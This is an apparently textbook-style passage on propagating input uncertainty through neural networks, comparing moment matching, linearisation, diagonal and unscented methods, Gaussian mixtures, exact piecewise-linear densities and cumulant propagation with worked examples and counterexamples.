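### Where the first error appears

In the previous section's example, two hidden neurons and a sum turned $x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$ into $|x|$, and the closed form gave the exact mean, 0.798, and the exact variance, 0.363. Now add a neuron in a second hidden layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x| - 1)$. It is active only when $x$ lies outside the interval from $-1$ to 1, so its true mean is

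$$2\int_1^\infty (x-1)\,\varphi(x)\,dx = 2\left[\varphi(1) - \Phi(-1)\right] = 0.1666.$$

The loop treats the pre-activation as Gaussian with mean $-0.202$ and standard deviation 0.603, so $\alpha = -0.335$. The ReLU formula then gives

$$-0.202 \times 0.3687 + 0.603 \times 0.3771 = 0.1528,$$

which is about 8% too low. The variance is further off. The loop gives 0.080 and the true value is 0.123.

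The true pre-activation never falls below $-1$ and has a long tail to the right, whereas the Gaussian is symmetric. Under the Gaussian, the neuron is active 37% of the time instead of 32%, but its average output when active is 0.41 instead of 0.53. Every formula in this calculation was exact, so better single-layer formulas would not help. A third layer would use the mean 0.1528 and variance 0.080 as though they were correct.

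### Why match the mean and the variance

Matching the first two moments is the best choice if one measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true density $p$ and an approximation $q$, this is the average under $p$ of $\log p(z) - \log q(z)$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Let $p$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $q$ be a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Up to a constant, the part of the divergence that depends on $q$ is

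$$-E_p[\log q(z)] = \log s + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

For any $s$, the minimum is at $m = \mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero at $m = \mu$ gives $1/s = \sigma^2/s^3$, so $s = \sigma$. The same argument works for vectors, with the covariance matrix in place of the variance.

The ReLU's output has a positive probability of being exactly 0, so it has no density and the divergence is undefined, as Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*. The expression above is still finite. Adding a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to the output makes the divergence finite too, and changes the best $s^2$ only by the variance of that noise.

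The order of $p$ and $q$ matters too, because averaging under $p$ heavily penalises a $q$ that has little probability where $p$ has a lot. The matched Gaussian therefore spreads over everything $p$ covers. If $p$ has two peaks, the Gaussian covers both, and its centre may fall in the empty space between them. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, contrast this with variational methods, which tend to fit only one peak.

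The optimality also holds only for one step at a time. At the second layer, $p$ is the output distribution when the previous Gaussian is the input, so it already differs from the true distribution. Gast and Roth therefore call the procedure a "greedy optimization" of the divergence for the whole network. In the example, the best Gaussian for the final output has mean 0.1666 and variance 0.123, but the loop returns a different one. In their experiments, Kuang and Lin use the best Gaussian, which has the true output's mean and covariance, as the reference.

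They also have a theorem on how the error grows. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the average of any test function whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size. Let $\delta_k$ be the distance between the true and the approximate distribution after layer $k$. Then

$$\delta_k \le C_k\,\delta_{k-1} + e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the new error from the Gaussian replacement at layer $k$, and $C_k$ is an amplification factor that depends on the layer's weights and nonlinearity. If the input noise has standard deviation $\varepsilon$, then each $e_k$ is of order $\varepsilon^4$, and for a fixed network so is the total. Linearisation generally has an error of order $\varepsilon^2$, because it misses the shift in the mean that curvature causes. For small noise, halving $\varepsilon$ therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 16 with moment matching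 and about 4 with linearisation.

The theorem requires four bounded derivatives, so it covers the GELU and the sine but not the ReLU or the Heaviside step. It also gives a rate but no usable numerical bound. The factors $C_k$ multiply from layer to layer, so the total can grow exponentially with depth, and the paper bounds each factor only by an unspecified polynomial in the sizes of the weights.

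### What to carry, and what it costs

Propagating the full covariance matrix takes much more computation than an ordinary pass. For a layer of width $d$, an ordinary pass multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes about $d^2$ multiplications. The product $WSW^\top$ takes about $2d^3$, as many as $2d$ ordinary passes through the layer, not counting the closed forms for the pairs. At width 4,096, that is 8,192 passes, and the covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries. Kuang and Lin correct the occasional claim that the computation grows only with the square of the width.

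On a GELU network with five hidden layers of 400 neurons and residual connections, their implementation took 88 milliseconds, while 65,536 sampled runs took 1.79 seconds. At that rate, sampling would complete about 3,200 runs in 88 milliseconds. The error in a sampled estimate of an output's mean depends on the output's standard deviation and the number of runs, and the input dimension doesn't appear in the formula. Their claim that the computation needed for sampling grows exponentially with the input dimension is therefore too strong for this estimate.

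**Diagonal propagation**, the version of the loop that takes the least computation, keeps only a mean and a variance per neuron. The linear step becomes $\mu = Wm + b$ and $v_y = (W \circ W)\,v$, where $W \circ W$ is the matrix of squared weights. The nonlinearity needs only the one-neuron formulas. According to Petersen and colleagues, this takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass.

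Gast and Roth built image networks this way. The only parameter their layers add to the ordinary network is the variance of the input noise. For max-pooling, which takes the largest value in a small patch, they repeatedly apply the exact formula for the maximum of two Gaussians, first along the rows and then down the columns. Because they train the network with these layers in place, the weights can adapt to the approximation.

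The formulas are differentiable, so one can also run the calculation backwards. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Through Input Uncertainties* (2018), Thiagarajan, Kim and colleagues froze a trained network, raised its output variance, and adjusted the input variances to account for the rise. In a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, the input that received most of the extra variance differed between a mild case and a severe one.

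**Linearisation** runs the network once at the mean input and computes its Jacobian $J$ there, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. It then approximates the output covariance as $J\Sigma J^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is now the input covariance. This requires no $d \times d$ matrix. According to Petersen and colleagues, computing $J$ takes about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer, so a single output needs about one extra run. The result includes all correlations between neurons, which diagonal propagation drops.

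They also prove that linearisation is optimal for a single ReLU, this time in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A ReLU with $\alpha = \mu/\sigma$ outputs exactly 0 with probability $\Phi(-\alpha)$, and a Gaussian with positive variance gives any single value probability 0, so the distance is at least $\Phi(-\alpha)$. Leaving the pre-activation's Gaussian unchanged achieves this bound. When $\mu$ is negative, $\Phi(-\alpha)$ exceeds one half, and the constant 0 does better, with a distance of $\Phi(\alpha)$.

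Total variation measures how much probability is misplaced, but not how far it moved. For a pre-activation with mean 1 and variance 1, linearisation has a smaller distance than the moment-matched Gaussian (0.159 against 0.181), but it gives a variance of 1 when the true variance is 0.75. If the mean is $-0.1$, the optimal choice is the constant 0, although the neuron is active 46% of the time and its true average output is 0.35. Optimality in total variation is therefore weak evidence that the mean or variance is accurate. The choice of measure also explains much of the disagreement in published comparisons, because Petersen and colleagues score methods largely by overlap with the true distribution, while Kuang and Lin score them largely by errors in the mean and covariance.

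Linearisation leaves the network's ordinary prediction unchanged, which Petersen and colleagues count as an advantage. Moment matching shifts the mean, which they say leads to poor predictions in networks trained without it. Whether the shift is a fault depends on the noise. If $x$ actually fluctuates, the average of $|x|$ is 0.798, and the ordinary prediction of 0 is wrong. Someone who adds imaginary noise only to probe a network's sensitivity may well want the prediction left alone. The objection is stronger against diagonal moment matching, where part of the shift comes from falsely assuming independence.

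Linearisation can also handle Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance to match.

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, use both simplifications in large trained networks, including language models. They give each hidden neuron a variance that grows as its pre-activation moves away from values in the training data, then propagate these variances with squared weights and squared slopes. They say a full covariance would take too much memory and compute for modern wide layers, and they justify the diagonal version by its results in detecting unusual inputs and in calibration. Those results are good evidence that the variance is useful, but weaker evidence that it is close to the true variance.

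The unscented transform runs the unmodified network on $2n+1$ chosen inputs, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions, and takes a weighted mean and covariance of the outputs. The chosen inputs are the mean and one point on each side of it along each axis, with weights that reproduce the mean and covariance of the input distribution. For one standard Gaussian input, the points are $-s$, 0 and $s$, and each of the outer two has weight $1/(2s^2)$.

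The result depends on the spread $s$, which the user chooses. In one version that Kuang and Lin test, the outer points lie $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, each outer point changes one value by about 55 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. The version now standard in filtering software puts the points a thousand times closer to the mean, so the method behaves much like linearisation.

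The table shows what each method gives for $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)$.

| Method | Work | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | | 0.167 | 0.123 |
| Full covariance | about $2d^3$ per layer | 0.153 | 0.080 |
| Diagonal | about 2 runs | 0.238 | 0.170 |
| Linearisation | 1 run and a Jacobian | 0 | 0 |
| Unscented, points at $\pm 1$ | $2n+1$ runs | 0 | 0 |
| Unscented, points at $\pm\sqrt{3}$ | $2n+1$ runs | 0.244 | 0.119 |

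Linearisation does badly on this example because the mean input sits exactly at the kink of $|x|$, where the slopes of the two hidden neurons cancel. Smaller noise would not fix this. If $x$ has standard deviation $\varepsilon$, then $|x|$ has mean $0.8\varepsilon$, and linearisation still gives 0.

### Four small networks, one for each method

Kuang and Lin give a counterexample for each of these methods, including their own. In each counterexample, changing a single parameter can make the method's answer arbitrarily wrong.

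Linearisation can greatly overestimate the output variance. If the network is $\sin(x)$ with $x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$, the slope at 0 is 1, so linearisation gives an output variance of $\sigma^2$. The true variance is $(1 - e^{-2\sigma^2})/2$, which never exceeds one half. With $\sigma = 10$, linearisation gives 100, while the true variance is about 0.5.

The unscented transform with points at $-s$, 0 and $s$ fails on the network $\sin(\pi x/s)$. The sine is 0 at all three points, so the method computes an output mean and variance of 0. With $x$ standard Gaussian and $s = 1$, the true variance is almost exactly one half. Anyone who knows the points can build a network for which the method gives the wrong variance.

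Diagonal propagation underestimates the variance in the network from the previous section, where $m$ neurons copy the same input. It treats the copies as independent, so it computes a variance of $1/m$ for their average instead of 1. The error compounds with depth. If each of $m$ neurons in the next layer averages the whole layer before it, and the layer after does the same, the computed variance falls to $1/m$ and then to $1/m^2$, while the true variance stays at 1. Petersen and colleagues report this layer-by-layer decay in their tests of diagonal methods.

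Full-covariance moment matching gets all three of these right because each network has at most one layer of nonlinearity. Kuang and Lin make it fail with two Heaviside steps in a row. The first neuron outputs 2 if $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise, so for a standard Gaussian input its output has mean 1 and variance 1. The second neuron outputs a constant $a$ if the first output exceeds 3, which never happens, so the true output is always 0. But a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with probability $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, so moment matching gives a mean of $0.023a$ and a standard deviation of $0.149a$. Increasing $a$ makes both arbitrarily large.

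Any fast method probably has some counterexample of this kind, because accurate propagation through a deep network is hard in general. In their filtering paper, Kuang and Lin describe it as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

The simpler methods also fail on a less contrived problem. The Lorenz system is a chaotic model of atmospheric convection with three variables, and Kuang and Lin estimate all three from noisy measurements of one. Earlier studies advanced the system by 0.01 time units or less per step, so that each step was nearly linear. They advanced it by 1, roughly a full cycle. With linearisation, the filter's typical error rose from 21 before each measurement to 71 after it, which is worse than reporting the same state at every step. With full moment matching, the error fell from 15 to 10. Diagonal propagation could not use the measurements,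 because it sets the covariance between the state and the measurement to zero, and the filter needs that covariance to correct its estimate.

### When are pre-activations close to Gaussian?

The usual justification for step 3 is the central limit theorem, which works best when each pre-activation is a sum of many independent terms of similar size.

Skewness helps show how close such a sum is to a Gaussian. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by $\sigma^3$, and it is 0 for any symmetric distribution. The output of a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input has a skewness of 1.64. If $d$ such neurons are independent and have equal weights, their sum has a skewness of $1.64/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.16 for 100 neurons. For comparison, $|x|$ has a skewness of 1.0, and replacing it by a Gaussian made the next neuron's mean 8% too low.

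In a narrow layer, the sum has too few terms to be close to Gaussian. With 12 neurons, the sum's skewness is still 0.47, and in the Heaviside counterexample the sum has only one term. A few dominant weights have the same effect in a wide layer. If one weight accounts for half of the sum of squared weights, the skewness stays near 0.58 however many small weights there are.

Correlation is the worst of these problems because extra width doesn't reduce its effect. Suppose that every pair of pre-activations in a layer has correlation 0.5 and that the next neuron adds the outputs with equal weights. As the layer widens, the skewness of the sum approaches 1.45, only slightly below that of a single neuron, because the neurons share a random component that remains however many are added. In trained networks, weights of both signs can cancel much of this shared component, so most cases are less severe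 than this one.

The accuracy of the Gaussian approximation depends on the number of independent sources of noise in the input as well as on the width. A layer of 1,000 neurons, half computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and half $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with weights of $1/500$ into the next neuron, still produces exactly $|x|$ and the same 8% error. The approximation suits an image with separate noise in every pixel much better than a controller with two noisy sensors.

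Step 2 also needs each pair of pre-activations to be jointly Gaussian, which is a stronger condition than each being Gaussian on its own.

When a network is applied repeatedly, these difficulties return at every step, because the distribution must pass through a layer only as wide as the state, such as three numbers for a system with three state variables. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* reports that propagating a single linearised Gaussian becomes unstable over repeated applications, and instead uses a method that resamples a set of particles. Mixtures of Gaussians and higher cumulants can also be carried from step to step.

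### Choosing a method

Linearisation is the natural first choice for small noise. In a ReLU or leaky ReLU network, it is exact for any perturbation that doesn't push a neuron across its kink. A quick test is to run the network on a few dozen noisy inputs and count the neurons that switch sides. If almost none do, linearisation is adequate for the mean and variance, and the computation it needs hardly depends on the width.

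Full-covariance propagation is worth the computation if many neurons switch and the layers have up to several hundred neurons, particularly when the noise enters through many inputs. It gives the same answer every time and has smooth gradients, which matters if the result is used in training.

At widths of several thousand, sampling becomes a serious alternative to propagating a full covariance. At width 4,096, one full-covariance pass takes about as much arithmetic as 8,000 random runs. If the output is close to Gaussian, that many runs give the variance to within about 1.6% and the mean to within about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Full-covariance propagation is the better estimate only if its error is smaller than that, and the two-layer example shows that its error can be much larger.

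Diagonal propagation suits very wide networks with compute for only two or three runs per input, when the variance is only needed to rank inputs by certainty or the network was trained with the approximation. It is a poor choice for estimating absolute variances in a network trained without the approximation.

The unscented transform suits a network that has only a few inputs and that we can run but not differentiate. With thousands of inputs, the transform takes thousands of runs, and it is then better to run the network on that many random inputs instead.

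## Mixtures of Gaussians and higher cumulants

Full-covariance propagation underestimated the mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)$ by 8% because it replaced $|x|$, which is never negative and has a long right tail, with a symmetric Gaussian. A Gaussian mixture avoids this by describing the distribution as a weighted sum of several Gaussian densities. Another method keeps a single Gaussian and adds higher cumulants, which measure how far the true distribution departs from it.

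### Splitting a wide Gaussian

Each component $c$ of a mixture has a weight $w_c$, a mean $m_c$ and a covariance $S_c$, and the weights sum to 1. To draw from the mixture, one picks component $c$ with probability $w_c$ and then draws from its Gaussian. The network does not change which component an input came from. Each component can therefore pass through the layers separately, by any of the methods in the previous section, and keep its weight. At the output, the overall mean and covariance are

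$$m = \sum_c w_c m_c, \qquad S = \sum_c w_c\left[S_c + (m_c - m)(m_c - m)^\top\right].$$

Splitting works because a Gaussian number with variance $\sigma^2$ has the same distribution as the sum of two independent Gaussians with variances $s^2$ and $\sigma^2 - s^2$. If we replace the second Gaussian by a short list of points with probabilities, each point becomes the mean of a narrow component with variance $s^2$. For a Gaussian with mean 0, the points 0 and $\pm\sqrt{3(\sigma^2 - s^2)}$ with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 give a mixture with the same first five moments as the original. We can split a random vector along one direction at a time, starting where the variance is large.

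The example below shows the effect on $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)$ with $x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$. The component means lie on a grid from $-4$ to 4, spaced one component standard deviation apart. Full moment matching propagates each component through both hidden layers.

| Standard deviation of each component | Components | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 1 | 0.1528 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.1603 | 0.120 |
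| 0.25 | 33 | 0.1665 | 0.123 |
| Exact value | | 0.1666 | 0.123 |

Halving the width of the components cuts the error in the mean from 8% to 4%, and halving it again cuts the error to 0.1%. The sudden improvement comes from the position of the kinks. In terms of $x$, the two first-layer neurons have their kink at 0, and the second-layer neuron has kinks at $-1$ and 1. Between neighbouring kinks every neuron is linear, so a component that fits there stays Gaussian and every formula is exact for it. A component that straddles one kink causes little error, because only one nonlinearity bends it. Most of the error comes from components that reach two kinks in successive layers. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the component centred at 0.5 reaches both 0 and 1, and moment matching gives it an average output of 0.031 when the true average is 0.042. That component and its mirror image at $-0.5$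 cause about 70% of the remaining error. Splitting therefore removes nearly all the error only once the components are narrow compared with the distance between kinks.

The components must be narrow in every direction in which the network bends, so their number grows exponentially with the number of noisy inputs. With three components per direction, 10 inputs need 59,049 components and 20 inputs need about 3.5 billion, and each component requires its own pass through the network. A program can save work by splitting only where the noise is large and the network bends. But very narrow components are nearly points, so the method amounts to numerical integration on a grid. Monte Carlo sampling error doesn't depend on the number of inputs in this way, so sampling probably works better when there are more than a handful of noisy directions.

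### Merging and pruning

A component can spread out again inside the network and straddle the kinks of a later layer, so a program may have to split it again. Splitting each component into three at each of five layers would turn one component into 243. Merging reduces the count by replacing two components with a single Gaussian that has their combined weight, mean and covariance. This is moment matching on a smaller scale, and it does little harm if the two components lie close together. Pruning deletes components with tiny weights and rescales the rest. That is usually harmless for the mean but dangerous for a violation probability, because the deleted components may be the ones in the tail that break the requirement.

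Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, use a split-and-merge algorithm for networks whose inputs come from physical sensors. Their main contribution is a criterion that uses the Wasserstein distance to control the splitting. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. They prove that the estimated output distribution converges, and report highly accurate output densities across many datasets and networks with a reasonable amount of computation compared with Monte Carlo.

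When fresh noise enters at every step, as in many control problems, the number of components can stay fixed without merging. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) replaces the current mixture with a fixed number of weighted points and moves each point through the system, where the new noise turns it back into a Gaussian. In one illustration, the procedure starts from eight components, fits a local Gaussian to each peak of the mixture, and places four points around each peak. Each point's weight is the probability of the region closest to it. The paper also gives a bound on the method's error. An ordinary trained network adds no noise between layers, so the points would not turn back into Gaussians.

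### Following the density exactly

In principle, a ReLU network needs no Gaussian approximation, because it is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions with flat faces, and on each region $r$ the network is a single linear map plus a constant. Krapf, Hagn and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Transformation*, push the input density through one region at a time. If the matrix $A_r$ of each linear map is invertible, the output density is

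$$p_Y(y) = \sum_r \frac{p_X(x_r)}{|\det A_r|},$$

where $x_r$ is the point of region $r$ that the network maps to $y$, and regions without such a point drop out.

In the example, the points $y+1$ and $-(y+1)$ both map to $y$, so the density of $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)$ is $2\varphi(y+1)$ for $y > 0$. The interval from $-1$ to $1$ maps to 0, so the output is exactly 0 with probability 0.683. Krapf and colleagues extend the formula to cases like this, where a linear map flattens a region into fewer dimensions.

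For general input densities, the formula leads to integrals without closed forms. Krapf and colleagues therefore cut each region into small simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, and treat the density as constant on each. They run the network at the centre of each simplex and add the simplex's probability to the matching bin of an output histogram. The error goes to zero as the simplices and bins shrink. But cutting every edge into $b$ parts makes $b^d$ pieces in $d$ dimensions, so the method, like mixtures, scales poorly with the number of noisy inputs.

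Their experiment used ReLU networks trained on 13 public datasets. They marked some values of the important features as uncertain, used statistical imputation to generate several replacements for each, and fitted a smooth density to the replacements. They then compared each method's output density with a Monte Carlo estimate, doubling the number of samples until the estimate stopped changing. Their error measure was the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities, which ranges from 0 to 2. Half of this integral is the share of probability that a method puts in the wrong place. Their own method scored between 0.012 and 0.304, and diagonal propagation with Gast and Roth's formulas scored between 0.522 and 1.856. On the Iris data, with a quarter of the selected values uncertain, their method scored 0.023 and diagonal propagation scored 1.854, which means diagonal propagation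 misplaced about 93% of the probability.

This is strong evidence that a Gaussian from diagonal propagation can approximate an output density poorly. It is weaker evidence against moment matching in general, because the input densities could have several peaks, diagonal propagation also assumes independence, and the comparison includes neither full-covariance propagation nor a mixture. Krapf and colleagues asked Zhang and Shin for the code of a 2021 mixture method but did not receive it. The comparison also omits ordinary Monte Carlo sampling with limited computation, the natural baseline for a method that runs the network at many points.

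*Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) avoids the regions by linearising the leaky ReLUs. It derives a density for each output from the resulting linear map, then joins the outputs with a Gaussian copula, which keeps each density and takes only the dependence between outputs from a Gaussian. In tests on networks trained to approximate integro-differential operators, the densities remained accurate for large perturbations, and the error was proportional to the size of the perturbation.

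### Cumulants

Splitting and grids are both impractical for an image with noise in 3,072 pixel values. But with so many separate sources of noise, the pre-activations of a wide layer are often nearly Gaussian, and a few extra numbers may describe most of the remaining difference from a Gaussian.

The first two cumulants of a random number $X$ are its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The third is the average of $(X-\mu)^3$, which is the skewness times $\sigma^3$. The fourth is the average of $(X-\mu)^4$ minus $3\sigma^4$. The third and all higher cumulants of a Gaussian are 0.

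Joint cumulants $\kappa[X_i, X_j, \dots]$ extend this to several variables. Their defining rule is that the average of a product equals a sum over all ways of dividing the factors into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For three factors,

$$\begin{aligned}E[X_iX_jX_k] ={}& \kappa[X_i,X_j,X_k] + \kappa[X_i]\,\kappa[X_j,X_k] + \kappa[X_j]\,\kappa[X_i,X_k]\\ &+ \kappa[X_k]\,\kappa[X_i,X_j] + \kappa[X_i]\,\kappa[X_j]\,\kappa[X_k].\end{aligned}$$

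Solving for the first term gives the third joint cumulant. With two factors, the same rule gives the covariance.

Linear layers are easy because cumulants are multilinear. If $Z = WX + b$, then

$$\kappa[Z_i,Z_j,Z_k] = \sum_{a,b',c} W_{ia}W_{jb'}W_{kc}\;\kappa[X_a,X_{b'},X_c],$$

and the same pattern holds at every order, except that the offset $b$ also shifts the means. At order two, this is the familiar $W\Sigma W^\top$. The rule is exact for any distribution that has the moments in question.

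The nonlinearity $g$ requires an expansion. Let $Y$ be a Gaussian with the same mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ as the true pre-activation $Z$, and let $c_k$ be the $k$-th derivative of $E[g(Y)]$ with respect to $\mu$. These are the same derivatives as in the power series of Wright and colleagues. The Hermite expansion of $g$ is

$$g(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{c_k\sigma^k}{k!}\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

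where $\mathrm{He}_3(u) = u^3 - 3u$, $\mathrm{He}_4(u) = u^4 - 6u^2 + 3$, and so on. Now average over the true distribution of $Z$. The terms for $k = 1$ and 2 vanish because $Y$ has the correct mean and variance. The average of $\sigma^3\mathrm{He}_3$ is the third cumulant $\kappa_3$ of $Z$, and the average of $\sigma^4\mathrm{He}_4$ is the fourth, $\kappa_4$. So

$$E[g(Z)] = E[g(Y)] + \frac{c_3\kappa_3}{6} + \frac{c_4\kappa_4}{24} + \cdots$$

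Ordinary moment matching stops after $E[g(Y)]$. In the example, $Z = |x| - 1$ has $\kappa_3 = 0.218$, and the ReLU has $c_3 = 0.348$ at this mean and variance. The third-cumulant correction is 0.0126, which raises the estimate from 0.1528 to 0.1655, within 1% of the true 0.1666. Adding the fourth cumulant worsens the estimate, lowering it to 0.158. The expansion works best when successive cumulants shrink quickly, as they do when a pre-activation sums many nearly independent terms, but here the pre-activation depends on a single random number.

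The joint cumulant of several neurons' outputs is a sum over ways of taking copies of each pre-activation and dividing them into groups. Each term is a product of the groups' joint cumulants and one coefficient $c_k$ per neuron, where $k$ is the number of copies taken of its pre-activation. The sum includes only groupings that link all the neurons together. It excludes groups whose cumulant is just the mean or variance of one pre-activation, because the coefficients already account for those. If all cumulants above the second are 0, only groups that pair copies from two different neurons remain, which gives the covariance formula of Wright and colleagues. Kendall published the special case of the step function with Gaussian inputs in 1941.

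**Cumulant propagation of order $K$** repeats these two steps through the network, keeping cumulants up to about order $K$ and truncating the sums over groupings. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced it in 2022, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, for arithmetic circuits, which are chains of additions and multiplications. The same year, Fischer and colleagues explained how to apply it to neural networks using Hermite expansions, and trained small models this way on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Their implementation handled cumulants only up to the covariance. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), extended the method to arbitrary order for fully connected networks with random weights.

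### When an index appears twice

A direct implementation of these steps does badly, because cumulants that contain the same neuron more than once are much larger than the others. In a random network of width $n$, two different pre-activations typically have a covariance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, while their variances stay roughly constant. At width 1,000, the typical correlation is about 0.03, so for two ReLU neurons with zero means and unit variances, the second term of the covariance series is about 1% of the first, and a program can drop it.

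For the covariance of a neuron with itself, the correlation is 1, so the terms of the series no longer shrink as the layer gets wider. The output of a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input has variance 0.341, but the first term gives only 0.25. Keeping only that term would make the variance of every neuron in the layer 27% too low.

**Power cumulants** solve this by replacing repeated indices with powers. For the variance,

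$$\kappa[X_i, X_i] = \kappa[X_i^2] - \kappa[X_i]^2,$$

where $\kappa[X_i^2]$ is just the average of $X_i^2$. For a Gaussian pre-activation, that is a one-dimensional integral with a closed form for the ReLU, so the variance needs no series. A third cumulant with one repeated index becomes

$$\kappa[X_i,X_i,X_j] = \kappa[X_i^2,X_j] - 2\,\kappa[X_i]\,\kappa[X_i,X_j].$$

The program treats the square of the ReLU as another nonlinearity with its own Hermite coefficients. All indices are then distinct, and the terms it drops are small in a wide network.

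**The extra trace** is needed only when $K$ is odd. The order-$K$ method is meant to have a mean squared error proportional to $1/n^K$, so at $K=3$ the typical error should be about $n^{-3/2}$. Fourth cumulants of four different neurons are about that small, so a program can ignore them. But $\kappa[X_i,X_i,X_j,X_j]$ is about $1/n$, which is too large to ignore. Tracking every such entry would take $n^2$ numbers, but Wu, Lecomte and colleagues found that their sum over all $i$ and $j$ is enough, because a random weight matrix mixes the previous layer's neurons and the next layer then depends mainly on that sum. At $K=1$, the corresponding number is the sum of the variances.

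With both repairs removed, the error no longer shrank as the network became wider.

### Orders one and two as procedures

For $K=1$, the program carries a mean vector $\mu$ and one number $v$, the average variance in the layer. A standard Gaussian input has $\mu = 0$ and $v = 1$. For each hidden layer:

1. Replace $\mu$ by $W\mu + b$, and set $\sigma_i^2 = v\sum_j W_{ij}^2$ for each neuron.
2. Compute the mean $a_i$ and the average square of each neuron's output from the one-neuron formulas, using $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$.
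3. Set $\mu_i = a_i$, and set $v$ to the average variance of the outputs.

This is even simpler than diagonal propagation, which keeps a separate variance for every neuron.

For $K=2$, the program tracks $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as in full-covariance propagation, but uses a shortcut for the covariances between neurons. After applying the linear rule, it computes each neuron's average slope $c_i$ (for the ReLU, $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)$) and replaces each covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ by $c_ic_j\Sigma_{ij}$. The means and variances still come from the one-neuron formulas.

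In both cases, a last linear step gives the output mean.

The shortcut keeps only the first term of the covariance series, while Kuang and Lin use the closed form. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues show that the closed form would improve the result only slightly in wide random networks, because the off-diagonal correlations are small. In a network with strong correlations, the shortcut can produce large errors. For the two neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, it gives a covariance of $-0.25$ instead of $-0.159$, so the variance of their sum comes out as 0.182, half the true 0.363. The closed form is therefore the better choice when applying order two to a small trained network.

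### Runtimes

The cumulants of order $K$ in a layer of width $n$ form an array with $n^K$ entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes on the order of $n^{K+1}$ operations. The basic algorithm therefore takes time proportional to $n^{K+1}L$ for a network with $L$ hidden layers. The table gives the two largest terms of the operation counts for ReLU networks.

| $K$ | What the program carries | Basic | Factorised |
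|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | means, average variance | $4n^2L + 66nL$ | the same |
| 2 | means, covariances | $7n^3L + 26n^2L$ | the same |
| 3 | also third cumulants and one trace | $\frac{7}{3}n^4L + 252n^3L$ | $30n^3L^2 + 39n^3L$ |
| 4 | also fourth cumulants | $\frac{5}{4}n^5L + 224n^4L$ | $24n^4L^2 + \frac{79}{3}n^4L$ |

An ordinary run of the network takes about $2n^2L$ operations. Order one therefore takes about as many operations as two runs, and order two at width 256 takes about as many as 900 runs.

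The factorised version never writes out the largest array. At $K=3$, it stores three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ with $n$ rows and $J$ columns each, such that

$$\kappa[X_i,X_j,X_k] = \sum_{m=1}^{J} A_{im}B_{jm}C_{km},$$

averaged over the orderings of $i$, $j$ and $k$. A linear layer then only has to multiply each of the three matrices by $W$, which takes on the order of $n^2J$ operations. Each nonlinearity adds $6n$ columns, so after $\ell$ layers $J = 6n\ell$, and the total over all layers is proportional to $n^3L^2$. The final answer is the same as the basic algorithm's. In general, factorising reduces the runtime from $n^{K+1}L$ to $n^KL^2$ for $K \ge 3$. In wide random networks, this is what allows the method to need fewer operations than sampling for the same error.

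The factorised version reduces runtime by a factor of the width only if constants and depth are ignored. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the terms in the table give a speedup of about five times at $K=3$, not 256. The factorised runtime also grows with the square of the depth, so at fixed width it exceeds that of the basic version once the network is deep enough. In wide networks, the factorised version uses much less memory. At width 4,096, the full third-order array has 69 billion entries, while the three matrices after four layers have about 1.2 billion.

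Operation counts also make the method look somewhat faster than it is. They assume code that skips the duplicate entries of symmetric arrays, which the published program doesn't do. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often do worse than sampling when measured by actual running time. The paper attributes most of this to a small share of the operations, which run in slow Python code. Better engineering could probably fix much of the problem.

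A more basic limitation is that the analysis of which cumulants are small depends on random weights. ARC expects that specific higher-order cumulants can matter much more in a trained network. It proposes giving the algorithm extra "advice" about which ones to track, updated at each training step, but this remains a plan. In the previous section's layer of 1,000 neurons, for example, the weighted sum is exactly $|x|$, and widening the layer brings it no closer to a Gaussian. For that network, 33 Gaussian components along the single input do better than any cumulant tried above.

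## Random weights: training Bayesian networks without sampling

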